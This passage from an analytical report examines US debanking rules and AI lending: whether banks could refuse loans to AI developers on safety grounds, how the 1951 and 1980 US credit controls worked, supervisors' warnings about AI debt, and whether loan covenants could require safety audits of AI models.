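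The OCC acknowledged that it could not measure the full extent of debanking, though Gould called the evidence "irrefutable". The Cato Institute's *What the OCC’s Debanking Report Shows—and Leaves Unanswered* counts only about 13 suspected cases of political or religious debanking. It also objects that the OCC largely ignored its own part in the problem, since regulators had required banks to manage reputation risk during the years under review.

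The October report does not accuse any bank of breaking the law. Banking Dive reported that Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, wrote of the OCC's preliminary findings of December 2025 that the banks' conduct was "100% legal" and that the OCC had found extra scrutiny, not denials. The October report does describe denials, such as PNC's, so only his point about legality still holds.

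### What if a bank refused AI loans on safety grounds?

If a large American bank refused to lend to any frontier AI developer because it thought their systems could endanger the public, the executive order would not automatically make that illegal, since the order instructs regulators and the OCC accepts that banks need not serve every customer. A developer would also have trouble claiming that the bank had discriminated against it for its political or religious beliefs.

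The bank's policy might still count as politicised debanking, because building AI systems is a lawful business. That would depend largely on whether concern about AI safety is a political reason, which the definition leaves open. The bank could say it was worried about accidents, not politics. But the OCC criticised coal policies that banks had adopted under pressure from activists and shareholders, and it would probably see a ban on AI lending the same way, especially if campaigners had asked for it.

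The decision could hurt the bank in other ways. The OCC says it will consider a bank's record on debanking when it reviews corporate applications, and it is considering further rules, according to Legal 500's *OCC Releases Report On Large Bank “Debanking Activities”* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to investigate whether the nine banks and others broke consumer finance laws, including requirements to tell applicants why they were rejected. Federal prosecutors have also sought account-closure records from banks (Ni, *DOJ subpoenas banks in widening Trump campaign against debanking*, 2026). Some states, including Florida, have their own fair-access laws.

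Suppose another bank turns down one AI project because the project's earnings would be only 1.1 times its debt payments, and the bank requires 1.3 times from similar borrowers. The bank records the calculation and offers to reconsider if the owners invest more. This refusal is based on the kind of objective evidence the OCC says it wants. A concentration limit should also be defensible if the bank applies it consistently and can justify it financially.

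A bank concerned about safety could try to present that concern as a credit risk. A serious accident might lead to lawsuits or an order to suspend a model, leaving the developer unable to pay. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a six-month suspension at 5% a year for a project that earns $1.5 billion a year and owes $1.15 billion a year in debt payments. Expected earnings fall by only 2.5%, which reduces the coverage ratio from 1.3 to about 1.27. But if the suspension happened, the project would be about $400 million short that year. The bank might therefore ask for a $400 million reserve, but it would struggle to justify refusing the loan.

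This calculation leaves out most of what worries people about AI safety, because a bank can lose no more than it lent, however much harm an accident does to everyone else. A bank that refused to lend because of the wider harm would be acting on something its credit analysis doesn't measure. Creating an "AI safety score" would not by itself solve this. The OCC was not persuaded that banks' scores for reputation, or for environmental and social issues, measured risk clearly, and the National Law Review article warns banks against relabelling the same subjective judgements.

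None of the lenders in these accounts from 2026 said it had refused a loan because it disapproved of AI. Lending patterns also show little sign of hidden disapproval, since banks that sold old loans were often trying to make room for new ones. But a bank that did disapprove would now have good reason to record only its credit objections.

The OCC does not supervise private credit funds, so a fund whose investors agreed could decline AI loans on safety grounds with much less to fear from bank regulators. The largest private lenders have shown no reluctance to make these loans, and Apollo and Blackstone helped finance Anthropic's chips.

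## Could governments use credit to set the pace of AI?

If one bank refused AI loans on safety grounds, most of the business would go to its competitors, but a government can ask every lender to hold back at once. The United States did so in 1951 and 1980 to fight inflation, and both times officials tried to favour some uses of credit over others.

### Lenders' committees in 1951

The Korean War set off a burst of borrowing and buying. In February 1951 President Truman asked his economic officials to study ways of limiting private lending, including voluntary action by private groups (Truman Library 1951). The Voluntary Credit Restraint Program began less than two weeks later. That autumn, Oliver Powell, the Federal Reserve Board member who chaired its national committee, explained to bankers how it worked (Powell 1951, *The Voluntary Credit Restraint Program*).

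The Federal Reserve wrote to about 90,000 lenders and asked them to consider what each loan was for, as well as whether the borrower would repay it. It asked them to keep lending for defence and essential civilian needs, and to discourage speculation and projects that could wait. About 375 bankers, insurers and other financiers sat on regional committees that gave opinions on doubtful cases.

In a bulletin on factories, the national committee doubted that companies could spend the roughly $24 billion they planned for expansion in 1951, beyond what defence needed, without pushing up prices. It had the same doubt about expansion paid for from companies' own savings, but lenders can refuse only the part a company wants to borrow. The committee revised the bulletin that December, under a title that referred to restricting finance for business capital spending (New York Fed's *Bulletin No. 2 (Revised)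 of National Voluntary Credit Restraint Committee* (1951)).

The programme made it easier for banks to refuse or delay loans. A North Dakota banker told Powell that he could now ask a customer to postpone a loan, confident that his competitors were following the same rules. Lenders had worried that such cooperation would break antitrust law, so the Attorney General approved the programme and Federal Reserve officials attended the meetings. Banks that agreed among themselves to limit AI lending today would probably need similar protection.

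Even Powell was unsure how well the programme worked. Business loans at large banks grew by $858 million in the third quarter of 1951, compared with $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 1950. But the Korean War had just begun in the earlier period, and by 1951 shops were overstocked and the Federal Reserve had tightened credit in other ways. Powell told Congress in *Statement of Oliver S. Powell* (1952) that the regional committees had reviewed about $4.3 billion of proposed borrowing and objected to $456 million, or roughly 11%. Those figures leave out the loans that companies decided not to request, which nobody could count.

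Powell also saw that a loan's stated purpose may mean little. A company can borrow for its payroll and spend the cash this frees on a new factory. A hyperscaler could likewise borrow for warehouses or offices and pay for chips from its own earnings.

### The credit controls of 1980

On 14 March 1980 President Carter invoked the Credit Control Act of 1969, and the Federal Reserve announced credit restraints the same day. The president of the Dallas Fed told lenders in his district that the measures needed their "wholehearted cooperation" (Baughman 1980).

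The Federal Reserve asked banks to keep the growth of their lending that year between 6% and 9%. In January and February, lending had grown at an annual rate of almost 18%. The Federal Reserve also asked banks to avoid financing takeovers and speculation, and to keep lending to farmers, small businesses and people buying homes or cars. A separate rule made lenders deposit 15 cents with the Federal Reserve, without interest, for every additional dollar of credit-card debt and some personal loans. It covered about $184 billion of consumer credit, less than 5% of all credit in the economy.

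Officials expected the consumer rule to have a modest effect. Paul Volcker, who chaired the Federal Reserve, later pointed out that card borrowing peaks before Christmas, so the rule for cards would not have cost lenders anything for months. Yet the economy "fell like a rock", he said in an interview quoted in Kling's *forgotten macroeconomic history*. People mailed their cut-up credit cards to the president, and sales of cars and mobile homes fell too, although the consumer rule exempted loans for both.

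By April total bank lending was shrinking, and only three banks were still growing faster than the limit. The Federal Reserve eased the controls in May and began to phase them out in July. Car sales then rose 28% between May and October. A recession had begun in January, so the controls did not start it, but the forecasting firm Data Resources estimated that they reduced the country's output by $23 billion.

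Some lenders found ways around the rules. The Federal Reserve had raised the cost of certain funds that banks borrowed to make loans, but banks could avoid the added cost by moving customers' loans to foreign affiliates. Money market funds faced a separate deposit rule, and their managers opened near-copies of the funds so that existing investors would not bear its cost.

Loans that banks had already promised were another problem. At the end of February, businesses had yet to draw $248 billion that large banks had committed to lend them. If they had drawn it all, the banks would have exceeded the 9% limit. The Federal Reserve suggested that banks encourage these customers to wait or borrow elsewhere. A government that capped AI lending would face the same problem with the delayed-draw loans that lenders have already signed.

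The law that Carter used expired in June 1982.

### What could officials do today?

Governments and supervisors still have several ways to influence lending to AI companies. Most of them act on banks.

| Tool | Who could use it | Does it reach private credit? | Does it reach hyperscalers' own cash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements for AI loans | Bank regulators | Only through the money funds borrow from banks | No |
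| Guidance or caps on lending to one sector | Bank and insurance supervisors | Partly, through insurers and funds' bank loans | No |
| Stress tests | Central banks and supervisors | Yes, if the funds take part | No |
| Disclosure rules | Securities regulators, supervisors and accounting bodies | Yes, if the rules cover funds | No, though investors would see more of what the companies owe |
| Conditions on public guarantees | Governments and public lenders | Only for deals that use a guarantee | Only if the company wants a guarantee |

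A capital requirement sets how much of a loan a bank must fund with its shareholders' money. Shareholders expect a higher return than depositors and bondholders do, so a higher requirement makes the loan more expensive. If the bank passes on the whole cost, the extra interest is roughly

x = k × (w − 1) × (e − d)

where k is the share of an ordinary loan that the bank funds with capital, w is the multiple that regulators apply to AI loans, e is the return shareholders expect and d is what the bank pays to borrow. Suppose k is 10%, e is 12% and d is 5%. If regulators required half as much capital again for AI loans (w = 1.5), the interest rate would rise by 0.35 percentage points. The $10 billion project in the earlier example could then borrow about $140 million less than the $8.5 billion it could borrow at 6%.

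Regulators would have to multiply the capital requirement by about 2.7 to match the 1.18-point rise in data-centre spreads that occurred without their intervention in the autumn of 2026.

A sector cap could do more, because a bank that has reached it cannot lend more to that sector, whatever interest rate borrowers offer. China's three red lines instead capped how much property developers could borrow. Guidance is usually softer than a cap. In 2006 American regulators told banks to expect closer scrutiny if their construction loans reached the size of their capital, but did not forbid them to lend more.

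Stress tests and disclosure rules don't directly limit lending, but they might reduce it, because a bank that learns how many of its loans depend on rent from OpenAI may decide to make fewer of them.

### What have supervisors said about AI debt?

The Bank of England's warnings became stronger as the borrowing grew. In October 2025 its researchers wrote that a fall in AI share prices would not necessarily do severe harm to financial stability, but that debt could make the harm worse (MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025)). That December the Bank warned of losses on lending and planned a stress test of private markets (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025)).

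The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank put hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, 世界新聞網 reported. It expected hyperscalers' AI-related bonds to make up around 8% of the year's bond sales by investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

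The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is also concerned about hidden debt. The three BIS economists who warned about off-balance-sheet vehicles in March called such arrangements "shadow borrowing". The bank's annual report in June, *Progress and peril* (BIS, 2026), added that borrowers might be pledging the same asset more than once. *Financing the AI boom*, by another group at the BIS (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt prices implied.

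The Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial authorities in 24 countries, was worried about private credit. AI companies accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, compared with 17% over the previous five years, according to The Guardian's *Global finance watchdog warns over private credit industry fuelling AI boom* (2026). The Board thought a shortage of electricity could delay or cancel projects and cause large losses. In its October 2025 report on financial stability, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned more generally about the high prices of a few technology companies' shares and about banks' growing ties to other lenders.

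In September 2026, Japan's Financial Services Agency listed data-centre finance among the areas it would monitor more closely, including how banks and life insurers screen loans and whether several of them are exposed to the same risks. The monitoring matters for American projects because Japanese banks helped lead the loans for Oracle's sites. But a senior official told Bloomberg that the agency did not intend to stop the lending, because the government regards AI data centres as a growth industry (Zaobao's *紧盯AI数据中心融资风险*).

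According to the Bank of Japan, Japanese banks have been lending more to foreign investment funds and other non-banks, which in turn fund hyperscalers (CNA, *Bank of Japan warns of risks from AI market shock, cyberattacks*). A supervisor who looked only at banks' data-centre loans would miss this indirect exposure.

All these institutions want the financial system to survive a fall in AI investment. In their warnings, none of them asks lenders to slow AI development for safety's sake. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a legal duty to protect the resilience of the British financial system, and must also consider the government's aims for growth and employment (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called for countries to cooperate on testing new AI models before and after release (Milliken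 and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*), but he did not propose using loans to enforce those tests.

Still, some of their analysis could support a slower pace. In a model in the BIS's annual report, companies spend more because each hopes to be among the few winners. The extra spending shrinks the sector's total payoff net of costs and can make it negative. If the model is right, a limit on every company's borrowing might leave the industry as a whole better off. The BIS does not propose such a limit. It says regulators may need to do more to curb risk-taking during booms, but it also recommends investment in the energy and digital infrastructure that AI needs.

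Governments might also want AI companies to borrow less so that governments can borrow more cheaply. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing could be large enough to push up interest rates worldwide, including for governments and households. In 1952 the US Treasury asked Powell's committee to discourage less essential borrowing so that investors would have more money for government bonds.

### Governments that want more AI lending

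The Bank of England eased capital rules for British lenders twice while warning about AI debt. The first cut came in December 2025, according to City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat*, and the Bank announced the second on the day of its November 2026 report. That cut, of 0.3 percentage points, should free about £100 billion for lending, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). It was meant mainly for banks that lend within Britain, so little of the money is likely to reach data centres in Texas. In June, the BIS had urged governments to resist broad loosening of bank rules.

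China is encouraging lending to AI companies more directly. Its central bank wants banks to lend more to those, and to software companies, that have little collateral, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. If American or European regulators restricted lending while China expanded it, critics would accuse them of helping Chinese developers catch up.

Public money could also replace private loans in the United States. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some financing for AI infrastructure. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee, and Sam Altman said the company did not want one for its data centres. The same month, the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island reactor whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy.

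Powell complained about the same conflict in 1952. His committee was asking towns to postpone projects, while federal housing programmes were expected to lead them to borrow $800 million. Some lenders also asked him why they should turn down profitable business if a government agency might make the loan anyway.

A guarantee would, however, give a government something to bargain with. If it lowered the interest rate on the $10 billion project from 9% to 6%, the project could borrow $8.5 billion instead of $7.4 billion, and it would save about $220 million in first-year interest on the first $7.4 billion. A developer might accept regular safety audits in return. A hyperscaler that could borrow at 5.5% in its own name would probably decline.

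### Could a loan require safety audits?

Banks already attach conditions about public harm to some loans. Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles in 2003, and many more joined later. Under the principles, a bank checks the environmental and social effects of a large project before lending. It puts the project in category A if the harm could be serious or irreversible, and in B or C if the risks are smaller.

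For a category A project, an independent expert reviews the borrower's assessment of the risks and its plan for managing them. The borrower then promises in the loan agreement to follow the plan and report its progress. If the borrower breaks that promise, the bank works with it to fix the problem and, if that fails, can use the remedies in the loan agreement. These checks can cover a data centre's water use or its effect on neighbours, but not the models that a tenant trains there.

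An AI version might treat any site large enough to train a frontier model as category A. Independent testers would examine the developer's safeguards before the lender made its first payment and again before later ones. The developer would have to report serious incidents, and the lender could withhold the next payment if the developer refused an audit.

Insurance is another way to require audits. In 2025 the start-up AIUC began offering insurance, a safety standard and audits for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance. An insurer pays when its customer causes harm, so it has more reason than a bank to care about accidents. But it pays only up to the policy's limit, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might be uninsurable.

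The best argument for loan conditions is that much of the system for enforcing them already exists. Lenders hire engineers to inspect a site before they release money, and they could hire model testers to do the same for AI models. A shared standard would also give a cautious bank the reassurance that the North Dakota banker valued, since a developer would face the same demand from competing lenders.

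Banks know little about AI safety, though, and an outside tester would need a clear standard for passing. An engineer can measure whether a substation delivers 200 megawatts, but there is no equally settled test of whether a model is safe to release. One critic of the 1951 programme said of its vague terms that "you could drive a truck through it anywhere", and bankers understood inventories and factories much better than they understand frontier models.

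The Equator Principles partly avoid this problem by relying on existing standards, mostly those of the World Bank's private-lending arm, and on national law in rich countries with strong environmental rules. An AI version that relied on national law would add little in a country without strict AI laws. The Principles are also voluntary, and JPMorgan, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left in 2024, although some said they would still use the Principles as a guide. US regulators would struggle to press the banks to adopt an AI version, because they are not allowed to push a bank to drop lawful customers for political reasons.

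### Who would have to keep the promise?

At Abilene, the borrower, Crusoe, leases to Oracle, which in turn leases to OpenAI, so Crusoe cannot promise that OpenAI will allow an audit unless both leases require it. The banks might be able to insist on such leases before lending, but not once the leases are signed. The condition would be easier to write into a chip deal like Anthropic's, in which the special-purpose vehicle leases chips directly to the developer.

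A developer could also do its riskiest work at sites without conditions. It might serve customers from an audited data centre and train its next model in one that a cloud company had paid for in cash. Powell's problem with borrowed money applies here too, because computing power is just as easy to move from one purpose to another. A condition would therefore have to cover everything the developer does, at every site.

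The penalty matters as well. Some loans already charge a slightly higher rate if the borrower misses an environmental target. On an $8.5 billion loan, an extra quarter of a percentage point would cost about $21 million a year. At the end of October Anthropic was taking in that much revenue every two to three hours, so the penalty would hardly affect its decision to release a model. Withholding the next installment of the loan would be a much bigger threat, but a lender with $4 billion in a half-built site would be reluctant to do it and would have strong reason to accept a weak audit instead.

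A government could take that decision away from the lender, but it would risk a sudden stop in borrowing like the one that followed the 1980 credit controls, which frightened people away from loans that officials wanted to protect. AI credit was already fragile in November 2026, when the Bank of England noted that some private credit funds were becoming more selective and that trouble at one company could affect the financing of similar projects. If regulators had announced even a mild restriction that month, lenders might have expected stricter ones to follow. Neoclouds and developers would have lost their funding first, which would have benefited the hyperscalers.

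Officials could reduce that danger by announcing the rules well in advance and applying them only to new loans. Builders could then finish the sites they had started, and lenders would have time to find competent auditors. But conditions on loans signed in 2027 would mostly affect data centres due in 2028 or later.
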